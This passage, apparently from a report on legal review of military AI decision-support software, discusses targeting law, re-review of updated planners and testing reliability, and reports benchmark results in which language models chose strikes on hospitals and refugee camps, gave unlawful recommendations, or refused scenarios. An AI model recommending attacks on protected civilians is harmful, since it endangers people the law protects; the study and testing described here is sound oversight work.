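A wrong entry does not automatically mean that the state has broken the law. Many lawyers would not treat an attack as a breach if the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake. But the Protocol requires a force to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and an officer who attacks on a middling score alone has ignored that doubt. Wolf adds that the whole method may amount to indiscriminate attack if an extremely high share of entries are wrong and the analysts do not correct them. The Protocol does not set an acceptable error rate, so a reviewer who has measured the rate still has to judge how much error the law allows.

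A state could also breach the Protocol by following advice that identifies every target correctly. The Protocol forbids bombarding several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. A system that nominates targets and merges nearby ones to save bombs could recommend such an attack.

### Proportionality: an estimate is not a judgement

Software can help assess the expected harm in the proportionality test, for example by estimating how many people are in a building. Weighing that harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" is a judgement, and the two have no common unit.

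Suppose headquarters has set a limit of ten civilian deaths, and the screen shows green because the software predicts nine. Such a limit can help send strikes that are predicted to kill more civilians to a more senior officer. But an officer who reads green as "proportionate" has skipped the legal test, because nine deaths could be excessive if the target is one driver but not if it is a missile launcher about to fire on a city.

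Buchan applies the rule to Where's Daddy?, which endangers whoever else is in the target's home. Because the system can track low-ranking fighters, whose deaths bring little military advantage, the harm to civilians may well be excessive compared with that advantage. Buchan would have the review warn commanders of this and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. Buchan would also have it tell them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby, or using a smaller or more precise munition.

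The course-of-action planner may give its highest ranking to the plan with the fewest predicted civilian deaths overall, but the proportionality rule applies to each attack. A plan predicted to kill 40 civilians could include one strike that kills 30 of them for very little military gain. Some states measure military advantage from an attack as a whole rather than from its isolated parts, but a campaign contains many attacks. A reviewer could require the planner to show its estimates for each strike where it has them, and could forbid staff from treating approval of the plan as approval of every strike in it.

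### Precautions: does consulting the system count as verification?

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers every stage, including choosing the features and the score that puts a person on the list. Otherwise a force could decide carefully what it may attack and still hit something else through carelessness. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken it for another building.

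Wolf reads a "feasible" precaution as one whose humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or the loss of genuine targets, not just one that is possible. Suppose a better set of features would halve the number of civilians wrongly listed but take a month to build. If 200 of every 1,000 people listed are civilians, the change would remove 100 of them, but if only ten are, it would remove five. The law may require accepting the month's delay in the first case but not in the second. Wolf's test leaves room for disagreement, since a commander and a humanitarian lawyer may value a month very differently.

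Consulting the target nominator can be part of verification, but it is not enough if other checks are feasible. The quality of the human check also matters. Analysts reportedly checked only that a person marked by Lavender was male, which would catch some mistakes but would not protect a civilian man. Wolf distinguishes checking whether an entry looks right on the software's own data from testing it against a feature the software has not used. The second kind, such as watching a building for military traffic, is the more promising condition for a reviewer to set because it does not depend on the same data.

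Israel's military says that it verifies targets as it would without AI. Even if it does, the older procedure may have a gap. Wolf explains that when soldiers meet someone in the field, they usually need to establish either that the person belongs to the enemy force or that they are a particular individual. A system that lists people first and locates them later requires the force to confirm both that the person listed is a fighter and, later, that the person it has located is the one listed.

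A staff can also breach the duty by ignoring its software. A committee reporting to the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 campaign said that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. If the nominator contained recent evidence that a barracks had become a school, failing to check it could be a breach. A reviewer might therefore require a staff to consult the system before striking but forbid it to rely on the system alone.

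A state could follow some harmful advice without breaking any of these rules. If the supply forecaster's mistake leaves a battery without guided shells, firing unguided ones does not breach the commander's duty to take feasible precautions, provided the attack is still proportionate and the shells are accurate enough to aim at the target. The attack may still be lawful even if more civilians die because of the forecast.

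### Human rights law: a breach before anyone acts

The target nominator processes phone records every morning, so it could violate people's privacy even if the analysts deleted every entry it produced. Having a human decide whether to attack does not affect that risk.

The law is unsettled on how far the right to privacy applies in war. According to Buchan, a reviewer would have to determine whether it protects people outside the state's territory, whether combatants have it as well as civilians, and when a force may restrict it during hostilities. Parties to the European Convention on Human Rights may also have to satisfy the European Court's eight-part test for mass surveillance. But IHL permits forces to gather information, which they need to tell fighters from civilians. Buchan again proposes conditions, under which commanders would consider limiting the scope, duration and intensity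 of the surveillance.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states ensure, among other things, that such systems do not use data gathered in breach of human rights. Current law does not clearly make an attack unlawful because the data behind it was gathered illegally. If illegally collected phone records lead a force to a real ammunition depot, attacking the depot can still comply with IHL, although the state remains responsible for the illegal surveillance.

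### Can anyone review these rules in advance?

Distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on the facts of each attack, which a reviewer in a ministry cannot know. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into a wood. That is probably an indiscriminate attack, unless the soldier is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports of an ambush planned from that wood, in which case it probably is not. A reviewer examining the rifle could not tell the two cases apart, which is a good reason for the traditional practice of leaving these rules to the commander.

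The ICRC still wants reviewers to apply these rules as far as they can foresee an item's use and effects. For example, a bomb with a very wide blast is hard to use lawfully against a target in a town. Reviewers can reach that finding without knowing the particular town or approving any future attack.

Advance review is easier to defend for advisory software than for rifles. The two soldiers in Buchan's example differ in the information they have, and the target nominator supplies such information. If software reported the ambush, whether the soldier was right to trust the report depends partly on how the software performs in such terrain, which a tester can study beforehand.

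No treaty rule seems to ban ranked lists as such, so a review that left out the context-dependent rules would cover almost nothing. That is some reason to think Article 36 was never meant for such software, but it does not show that a review would be impractical.

### Does the review include the law on the use of force?

The law on the use of force, or *jus ad bellum*, determines when one state may use force against another. According to *Use of force*, from RULAC, a Geneva database on armed conflict, the UN Charter and customary law prohibit such force with two generally accepted exceptions: self-defence against an armed attack and action that the UN Security Council has authorised.

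Self-defence has two further limits. Under *necessity*, a state may use force only if peaceful means would not deal with the attack. *Proportionality* limits the response to what is needed to stop the attack and, on many accounts, to prevent its continuation. This test differs from proportionality in IHL, since a response can kill no civilians and still be disproportionate as self-defence.

The International Court of Justice applied both limits in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. After an American warship struck a mine in the Gulf in 1988, the United States responded by attacking Iranian oil platforms and naval vessels. The court found that the attacks were not proportionate self-defence, because the mine had badly damaged one ship without sinking it or killing anyone, and nobody had established who laid it.

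Read literally, Article 36 includes the Charter's rules on the use of force, since the Charter is surely among "any other rule of international law" that binds a state. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, lists the law on the use of force among the branches of law one could use to analyse military AI. But the ICRC guide does not include it in its detailed list of rules for reviewers, and Buchan names human rights and environmental law instead. Leaving it out makes sense for most weapons. Any rifle could be used in a war of aggression, so a reviewer would learn nothing about a particular rifle by asking whether it could be.

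A reviewer may consult the UN Charter's rules on the use of force as well as IHL, even though lawyers keep the two bodies of law separate so that soldiers on both sides have the same duties whoever started the war. The separation means that complying with one body of law does not excuse breaking the other. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice applied both to decide whether the threat or use of these weapons was ever lawful, which is close to a reviewer's question. Judge Guillaume noted that the states before the court had argued as if the two were unrelated, according to *new developments since the icj ao*, slides from PNND, a network of parliamentarians working on nuclear disarmament.

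Human rights law can lead to the same result. In its 2018 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee said that a state violates that right if it kills people through an act of aggression. The comment is not binding, but a reviewer who applies human rights law and accepts the comment must consider whether a recommended war would be lawful.

The literal reading seems right for the course-of-action planner, though there is no public evidence that reviewers apply it. Unlike a rifle, the planner can affect whether a state goes to war. Its normal use includes decisions that the UN Charter regulates, such as whether to hold the line or strike across a border.

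### Unlawful escalation and unwise escalation

Suppose a neighbouring state's battery shells a border post for twenty minutes, killing six soldiers, and then stops. The neighbour says that a local officer acted without orders, and starts withdrawing the battery. The AI planner's top-ranked option is to destroy the neighbour's air force at five desert bases, because it predicts few losses and a quick victory. Every target is military and no civilians live nearby, so the plan could comply fully with IHL. But it would almost certainly be unlawful as self-defence, because the attack is over, talks could prevent another, and destroying an air force goes far beyond what is needed to stop one battery.

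Now suppose the shelling continues, more batteries join in and the neighbour refuses to talk. The planner recommends striking the batteries and the headquarters that directs them, 30 kilometres inside the border. This would probably be lawful, as a necessary and proportionate response. But the headquarters also controls the neighbour's short-range nuclear missiles, and its government might see the strike as an attempt to disarm it. A commander could sensibly hit only the batteries because of the danger of nuclear war, even though the law probably permits the larger attack.

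An AI planner that always recommended the least violent option could still lead its users to break the law. A blockade, for example, may look milder than an air campaign, but IHL forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare.

Lawyers also disagree about how long the limits on self-defence last. Some hold that necessity and proportionality restrict a defending state throughout a war. Others think that once a full-scale war has begun, the state may fight on to victory as long as it complies with IHL. If the planner advises opening a new front in the second year, that advice needs a fresh check against the Charter on the first view, but may not on the second. The reviewer would have to follow the state's own position.

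No rule of international law forbids escalation as such, so a reviewer cannot reject the planner merely because it recommends more forceful action in tests than experienced officers would. But the reviewer can ask whether its normal use would lead the staff towards unlawful force. A planner that receives no information on whether an attack has ended, or who was responsible for it, cannot separate necessary responses from unnecessary ones. This defect has legal consequences, and testers could find it before any crisis.

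The reviewer cannot decide in advance whether a future strike will be necessary, because that depends on facts and political decisions that do not yet exist. A workable condition would require the software to flag every plan that involves crossing a border, attacking a new state or exceeding the force's current authority, and require the staff to obtain legal advice and political approval before adopting a flagged plan.

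Ministers, commanders and their policy advisers should decide whether a lawful strike is worth the risk of a wider war. They may refuse to buy a planning system that passed its legal review, or order its makers to have it rank restrained plans higher. A ministry could also ask its review committee to comment on escalation risks, but the committee should keep those comments separate from its legal finding.

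## When a system counts as new and must be reviewed again

Reviewers approve the version of the course-of-action planner that they tested, but the supplier may change it a month later. Article 36 applies only to a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that accepts that the planner is a means of warfare must therefore decide when a changed planner counts as new.

### Four triggers and a subscription

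The treaty's four triggers (study, development, acquisition and adoption) suit a missile, which goes from an idea to a prototype, a purchase contract and then a unit in the field. They are harder to apply when a ministry pays a company for access to software that the company runs and keeps updating. Goussac and Liivoja note in Articles of War that armed forces acquire some AI more like a service than a good, which complicates a review process built around a linear purchase.

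Study begins when a state examines an item for military use. Buchan includes research that the state pays a company or university to do. If a company builds a planner at its own expense for the open market, Article 36 does not apply until a state scrutinises the product, for example when an official considers an export licence. A state that is considering buying the planner is already studying it, and Vestner and Borgesano, also writing in Articles of War, would have the state conduct the review while it assesses the offer. The duty also covers software first meant for civilian use, so a state that is developing surveillance software for its police must review it once it decides that the software would be useful in war.

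The supplier may have finished most of the development before the ministry hears of the planner. But the ministry's engineers must still connect it to their own maps and force data and write its instructions, which is arguably development by the state. Reviewers should examine this stage most closely, because it turns the supplier's product into the one the staff will use.

Acquisition happens when the ministry signs the contract, but a subscription also entitles it to versions that nobody has built yet. A review before signature can cover only the version on offer, so if the planner enters service a year later, the staff may start with a version the reviewers never saw. The shorter review that Buchan allows at adoption makes sense only if the item is still substantially the same.

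A state that buys an AI planning system must still conduct its own review because outside parties, as McClelland warned, "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". Britain conducts its own review even of equipment that another state's armed forces already use. An ally's approval may not apply to the buyer, because the ally may have joined different treaties or may use the system with different forces. If the ally is the United States, it may never have reviewed the system. The buyer can still use the seller's or the ally's test results as evidence if its own experts can check the test methods.

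### Two views of what makes a system new

According to the ICRC's *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), an item is new to a state that is about to acquire it for the first time, even if other armies have used it for decades. There is more disagreement about whether an update to a system the state already has makes that system new.

Buchan holds that an existing system becomes new only after a material change. For example, AI software that a state uses to defend its own networks would need a new review if the state modified it to pursue attackers into theirs. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not require one, because the drone still does the same things. The Tallinn Manual similarly distinguishes "significant changes" from "minor changes" that do not alter a cyber tool's operational effects. McKee and Colclough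 explain in Articles of War that the US Army requires a new review when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects. The UK Ministry of Defence set a lower threshold in 2016, when it promised further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

Other lawyers want reviews to continue for as long as a system is in service. Australia's 2024 guide takes this approach to autonomous weapons, and Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders supported it in a 2023 article. Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, divides the longer process into three stages. Lawyers first inform the designers of the state's legal obligations, then determine whether the system is lawful, and finally monitor whether it remains lawful in use, a stage Copeland calls governance.

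The two positions are closer than they appear, because monitoring a system does not require deciding again after every update whether it is lawful. Australia itself has used both ideas, since its Department of Defence's 2020 instruction required a review of "new or materially modified" weapons, means and methods. The positions differ mainly on whether the treaty obliges anyone to look at the system between material changes. Buchan says it does not, and the text supports this, because use is not one of the four triggers for review.

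But Buchan also holds that a state must review an item again when the state's legal obligations change, for instance because it has joined a treaty, even though the item itself is the same. If a new rule can require another review, it is hard to see why new evidence cannot. Lawand and colleagues call for another review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the purchase. Under Belgium's rules, an item goes back to the country's committee when relevant new information appears. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) favours procedures that automatically trigger another review when there is new evidence of harm.

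### What each position costs and misses

Buchan's approach costs little and suits equipment whose behaviour engineers can predict. They know roughly how a lighter airframe will affect a drone, but much less about how a new batch of training data will affect a planning system. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that small changes to a model's data or training process can shift its behaviour significantly and in ways that are hard to interpret. Often nobody can tell whether such a change is material without testing the system, so a ministry that tests only after material changes may miss some of them.

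Small changes can also add up. If twenty updates each raised the error rate of the planner's casualty forecasts by half a percentage point, no single update might look material, but together they would raise it by ten points. Software can also become unreliable without any update. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stopped recognising them as targets. The weapons had not changed, so on Buchan's test there was nothing new to review until someone updated them.

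Whole-life review would catch more of these problems, but it takes far more staff time. According to Wood and Hamilton, the testing required for a review can take longer than the supplier takes to produce the next version. A ministry that can complete twenty reviews a year could use all of them on a single planning tool that changed every two or three weeks.

Monitoring is also weaker for advice than for weapons. Staff can record whether a missile hit its target. But if the planner ranks six plans and the commander carries out the first, the staff never learn how the other five would have gone, so the operational record won't show whether the software wrongly ranked a better, lawful plan fifth. Monitoring could also become a routine in which people file reports but nobody with the power to withdraw the planner decides whether it is still lawful.

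A ministry can combine the two approaches. It can test the planner after every change that could affect its advice, and send it back to the lawyers if the change or the test results undermine the reasons for the original approval. This applies Buchan's threshold to the legal decision without assuming that anyone can recognise a material change by looking at it.

### Five changes to the planner

Suppose reviewers have approved the planner for peacetime planning, with a limit on how often its forecasts may be wrong and a requirement that it flag every plan that involves crossing a border. Whole-life review would cover all five of the changes below. Buchan's test distinguishes among them, though not always clearly.

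| Change | Material on Buchan's test? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced underlying model | Probably | Fresh review |
| Retraining on new operational data | Often unclear before testing | Repeated tests; fresh review if the results break the approved limits |
| Rewritten system instruction | Depends on what it controls | Fresh review if aims or safeguards change; otherwise repeated tests |
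| New data feed | Yes, if it adds a function | Fresh review if it adds a function or raises a new legal issue; otherwise repeated tests |
| Move to live operations | Yes, because the use changes | Fresh review, unless the first one covered this use |

The planner needs a second review if the supplier replaces its underlying model, the general-purpose AI model on which the planner is built. The planner still drafts and ranks plans, but the new model writes every one of them, whereas the lighter airframe in Buchan's example leaves the drone's targeting unchanged. Even if the new model is better on average, it may fail in cases that the old one handled well. The second review will be shorter than the first because the reviewers can keep their analysis of which rules apply, but they have to replace nearly all their evidence about performance.

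Retraining adjusts the existing model, for example with records from recent exercises or fighting. McKee and Colclough think the US Army should consider at what point retraining an approved autonomous system on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review, but do not propose an answer. The planner should first be tested again, because this kind of retraining is meant to preserve its function and a full review each time would discourage useful corrections. The tests must cover more than the theatre that supplied the new data, since the planner may improve in the desert but get worse in cities. If its error rate exceeds the approved limit, the legal finding no longer has a factual basis and the lawyers must reconsider it.

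A system instruction is standing text that tells the model what to do before an officer types a request. Even a short edit to it can require a new review, though a ministry may be tempted to treat it as a minor setting because an engineer can rewrite it in an afternoon. The planner should go back to the reviewers if it is told to rank plans by speed of victory instead of by expected losses, because that changes its aim. It should also go back if an engineer deletes the instruction to flag border crossings, because that removes a condition of the approval. Asking for shorter summaries is probably a minor change, but it still calls for tests, since a shorter summary may omit a risk.

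A new data feed can also be a bigger change than it seems. Better weather reports would improve the planner's estimates of how fast units can move, and repeating the tests should be enough. A feed of intercepted phone calls raises privacy questions that the first reviewers had no reason to consider. If the planner uses the calls to attach named targets to its plans, it is also doing the target nominator's job. This resembles Buchan's example of defensive software that engineers modify to attack other networks, and it requires a new review before anyone connects the feed.

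The move to live operations may involve no change to the software, so a ministry that tracks only version numbers would miss it. In peacetime, officers may have weeks to criticise a plan, and a bad one spoils only an exercise. In a war they may have an hour, the data may be incomplete, and the enemy may be trying to deceive the software. Reviewers judge the planner by its expected use, and that use has changed. If the first review covered live operations, the ministry needs only to confirm that the conditions still hold. If it covered only peacetime planning, or if the ministry skipped the review because it regarded the planner as a training aid, the reviewers must assess the planner for live operations before the first one begins.

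### What the supplier's contract must provide

A ministry cannot follow any of these rules if the supplier changes the planner without notice or withholds performance data. Lawand and colleagues advise buyers to obtain all relevant data before the purchase. With a subscription, each new version makes some of that data outdated, so the supplier's duty to provide current data must last as long as the service.

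The contract should require a record of each version's underlying model, training data, system instruction, data feeds and settings. If the record gave only a product name and version number, a reviewer investigating a bad recommendation could not tell which of these had changed. The supplier should also keep past versions available so that testers can run the old and new planners on the same problems.

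The planner's maker must notify the ministry of changes early enough for the ministry to test them before they take effect. Two days' notice is too short if the tests take ten. The ministry should be able to refuse an update until it has finished testing. The same terms must bind subcontractors, because the maker may rent the underlying model from another company, which could alter or withdraw it without the maker's consent.

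The ministry should have access to test data that covers failures as well as average scores, in enough detail for its experts to repeat the tests. It also needs the right to run its own tests. The US Army's 1979 regulation is a precedent, since it required a weapon's developer to supply further information and conduct experiments when the Army's chief lawyer asked. A ministry can extend such duties to companies through their contracts. The Australian Department of Defence's instruction, for example, obliges contractors to consult the department's lawyers if their contract includes that term.

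Urgent security fixes need an exception, because a supplier that finds a flaw an enemy could use to break into the planner should not have to leave it open for ten days. The contract could let the supplier install the fix at once, provided that the fix changes nothing else and that testers examine the updated planner afterwards.

### Proposals for faster reviews

Most recent proposals come from American authors worried about drones and autonomous weapons. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to buy and field small drones much faster. Michael Meier warns in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) that if junior units make more of these purchases, weapons could reach the battlefield without any legal review. Meier would let military lawyers closer to the front conduct reviews with help from the central office. He would also create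 a procedure for modifications, under which only significant changes might need a new review.

McKee and Colclough make similar suggestions in Articles of War. Lawyers in units could write preliminary reviews and send them up for approval. A central board could set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, using AI to help sort them. In another version, the central office would review a base system, and lawyers in the theatre of war would review later modifications.

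This last proposal suits the planner best if the first approval lists which changes local lawyers in the theatre may accept. They could then approve a retrained version whose test results stayed within the limits, but would have to send a replacement model back to the centre. Without the list, they would have to judge complex software with little technical help while working for a commander who wants the update.

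Wood and Hamilton would start earlier, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to give advice on request. They argue that a review that begins only when a system is ready for use lags behind the technology, and that any defect found then requires expensive changes to every version built on the faulty one. Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* describes an Australian initiative that also encourages companies to consider IHL during research, well before the formal review.

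Early advice could prevent mistakes such as building a planner that cannot record why it ranked one plan above another. But the company decides whether to ask for the advice and whether to follow it, so the advice cannot count as the state's review. The adviser who helped design the planner also should not be the official who approves it.

Updates to the planner are also less urgent than updates to the weapons that prompted these proposals. A drone that cannot recognise a tank covered in tyres may be useless until somebody updates it. A headquarters can usually keep using last month's planner, or draft its plans by hand, while reviewers examine the new version, as long as the contract requires the supplier to keep the old one running.

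## Testing whether the recommendations are reliable

A reviewer who sets a maximum error rate for the planner's forecasts needs somebody to measure the actual rate. Engineers can test a missile by measuring how far from the target it lands, but to test advice they first have to decide what good advice is.

### What reliable advice means

Advice is reliable if its facts are correct, its options are lawful, the software gives the same answer when asked the same question, the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and an enemy cannot easily deceive the software. Each of these five properties needs a separate test.

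| Property | How testers measure it | Legal question it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Compare outputs with cases whose true answer they know | Distinction: how often would the list lead a staff to civilians? |
| Lawful options | Have lawyers judge recommendations in realistic scenarios | Would normal use lead to breaches of IHL or the UN Charter? |
| Stable answers | Repeat each question, then reword it | Do the reviewer's test results predict what the staff will receive? |
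| Accurate confidence | Group outputs by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right | Doubt: when does an analyst have to look further? |
| Resistance to deception | Feed in false, contradictory and doctored reports | Precautions: how far can the output count towards verifying a target? |

The supply forecaster is the easiest of the three invented systems to test, because after 72 hours the staff know how many shells each unit fired.

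*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple measure of stability. The tester repeats a task several times and records *p*, the share of attempts that succeed. The score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistent failure scores well because people can plan around a predictable error. If the planner flags a border crossing in four runs out of five, it scores only 0.36. A reviewer who ran the test once would probably see the warning and pass the system, and some headquarters would later receive the same plan without the warning.

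Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Many models handled software tool failures well but did worse when testers reworded an instruction. The tasks were web research and customer service, not military planning. Still, staff officers also word the same question in different ways, so testers should vary the wording of their questions.

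An average score can hide the most serious failures, since it can count a misstated fuel stock the same as a recommendation to shell a hospital. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, so testers need to record consequences as well as frequency. A reviewer should set a separate limit for unlawful recommendations, so that accurate fuel forecasts cannot offset them.

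### A 95 per cent accurate system and a mostly wrong list

Suppose the target nominator screens 10,000 people in a city, of whom 200 are lawful targets. It finds 90 per cent of those targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Lawful targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not on the list | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

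Only 180 of the 670 names, or about 27 per cent, are right. Yet the software classified 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy.

The list is so poor because lawful targets are rare. There are 49 other people for each one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them adds more names than correctly flagging most of the targets. If the same software screened 10,000 people around an enemy base, half of them lawful targets, it would list 4,500 correctly and 250 wrongly, making about 95 per cent of the list correct. The reviewer therefore needs to know whom the force will screen, and could approve the nominator for the base but not for the city. To make nine names in ten correct in the city, engineers would have to cut the false alarms from 490 to 20, wrongly flagging about 0.2 per cent of the residents who are not lawful targets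 instead of 5 per cent.

The 490 wrong entries need not lead to unlawful attacks, because analysts should remove them, though people also make mistakes in checking. But the Protocol requires a force to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a list on which nearly three names in four are wrong gives an analyst reason to doubt every name. The Protocol does not specify how much certainty is enough. A commenter on a 2019 ICRC blog post asked whether a review should require software to match or exceed a human who does everything feasible to distinguish targets from civilians. Matching such a person seems a sensible minimum, and it is a stricter standard than matching what the staff achieved before they had the software, since they may have been careless.

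Testers also need to know who the 200 lawful targets are. If they take the answers from the same phone records that the nominator uses, it will score well by repeating the records' mistakes. If they count everyone killed in past strikes as a fighter, it will gain points for listing similar people. They must also investigate a sample of the people it did not flag, or they will not learn that it missed 20 lawful targets.

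*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) gives another reason to distrust advertised success rates: some systems keep changing as new data comes in. It adds that even a low error rate could endanger thousands of civilians if the software produces targets fast enough.

Scores on the list can help only if they separate good entries from bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. A system is *calibrated* if, for example, 80 per cent of the names it scores at 80 per cent are right. It *discriminates* if right names tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. If the nominator gave all 670 people on its list a score of 27 per cent, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the analyst could not tell from the scores which 180 to keep. In the models they tested, calibration had improved noticeably, while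 discrimination had improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks. A reviewer who sees only a calibration figure should ask for a discrimination figure too.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If testers set the planner 300 problems and lawyers find no unlawful recommendations among the answers, the true rate of unlawful recommendations could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 300 lawful answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5 per cent, so 1 per cent is about the highest rate consistent with the results at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. When a test finds no unlawful recommendations, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit, which is called the 95 per cent upper bound.

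If the armed forces then used the planner 2,000 times, they could receive about 20 unlawful recommendations. They might also receive none, because the bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence fairly well, not the most likely one. The testers would need about 3,000 trials without an unlawful recommendation to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, or two in 2,000 uses. Each trial takes a lawyer's time, so a ministry will probably have to accept a looser bound and rely on staff to catch any remaining unlawful recommendations.

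This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Testers can easily break the first assumption by accident. If they write ten scenarios and run each thirty times, they have 300 answers but perhaps little more evidence than ten trials would give. After ten clean trials, the upper bound is 26 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask how many different situations the planner was tested on, as well as how many answers it gave.

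The second assumption is harder to rely on in war. Testers build their problems from exercises and past conflicts, but the next enemy may fight differently, reports may arrive late or not at all, and commanders may most want advice in unprecedented situations. Assaad and Dorsey argue that no data set can capture every aspect of a battlefield, particularly when civilians move through it, and that no simulation can fully reproduce one.

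American test officials accept much of this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because the models are complex and opaque, their output is hard to predict, and small changes in the input can alter it. The guidebook quotes advice to run thousands of simulated cases and then use live trials to check that the system behaves the same way in reality. But no known method can validate a simulation for conditions in which testers have no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly, which for most armed forces includes a war against a major power.

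The guidebook also recommends recording the inputs the system receives in service and comparing them with the test data. This would help with the planner, whose advice is hard to check afterwards. If the test problems involved four enemy brigades and good satellite pictures, and the headquarters now faces twelve brigades through thick cloud, the ministry can see that the 300 trials no longer represent the planner's work, without having to know whether the latest plan was good.

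American guidance still has gaps. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, none of the armed services had published standards for validating machine-learning models. The guidebook also left the emerging problems of testing generative AI to later editions, although Thunderforge and COA-GPT both use large language models. The same office issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that September. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests, which examine a system in realistic conditions, and covers both AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A party to the Protocol could use results from such tests in an Article 36 review.

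### Tests for unlawful advice

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often language models choose targets that the law protects. It adapted its set-up from crisis simulations that measure escalation. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries in an air conflict. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" ones such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Three models each played 30 simulations.

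| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

The middle columns can give opposite impressions of the same behaviour. Six countries choosing three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. But two-thirds of its simulations contained at least one such strike. A staff that consults a planner many times during a campaign should care more about how many simulations contained a strike, because one unlawful attack is enough to breach the law.

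Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each strike on a civilian or dual-use target would kill. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough because Drinkall assigned each type of target the average death toll of three historical attacks. If the trend is real, a tester who asks only one question could miss a danger that grows over a long exchange.

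The study cannot predict how a military planner would behave. The models acted as governments rather than advisers, no humans played the same scenarios for comparison, and developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones. Drinkall acknowledges that making half the listed options strikes may have encouraged aggressive choices. A strike on a dual-use object may also be lawful if the object is a military target and the attack meets the other rules. The most useful result is that the models behaved differently in identical situations. The gap in civilian strikes is statistically clear only between LLaMA and Gemini, but it is large enough to make a ministry's choice of underlying model a legal matter as well as a technical one.

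*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model was asked to recommend a course of action. Where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation 92 per cent of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did so 31 per cent of the time. Models that recognised more of the relevant rules also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to notice the rule. Disproportionate force was the most common violation (38 per cent), followed by attacks on protected sites (27 per cent).

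Small models matter because a unit in the field may have no connection to a large one. Engineers often compress a model further to fit it on portable hardware, and when Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B, its rate of lawful recommendations fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. A reviewer who tested only the full model would therefore learn little about the compressed version used in the field. A simple change, having five of the models reason step by step before answering, raised their compliance by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

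GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18 per cent of the scenarios. All three commercial models refused those based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. Refusing is not illegal, but a headquarters should find out before a crisis whether its AI planning system will stop working during one.

The marking also needs scrutiny. Military-law experts wrote the checklists, but three language models applied them as judges, and all three were among the nine models being tested. In a trial on 27 scenarios, judges with a checklist agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71 per cent for judges without one. Even with a checklist, then, a judge disagreed with the experts in about one case in nine on average, more often than the best model gave unlawful advice. A ministry could use automated judges to sort thousands of answers, but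 lawyers should mark a sample themselves, including some that the judges passed.

### Plans with no single right answer

Lawyers can often agree that a plan is unlawful, but it is harder to agree on whether a lawful plan is good. One commander may accept 50 more casualties to reach a river before winter, another may prefer to wait, and both can give sound reasons. A good plan can also fail against a lucky enemy, so the outcome doesn't show whether the plan was good. Because testers have no single correct answer to compare a recommendation with, they ask experts what any competent plan for the situation would have to contain, and check for that.

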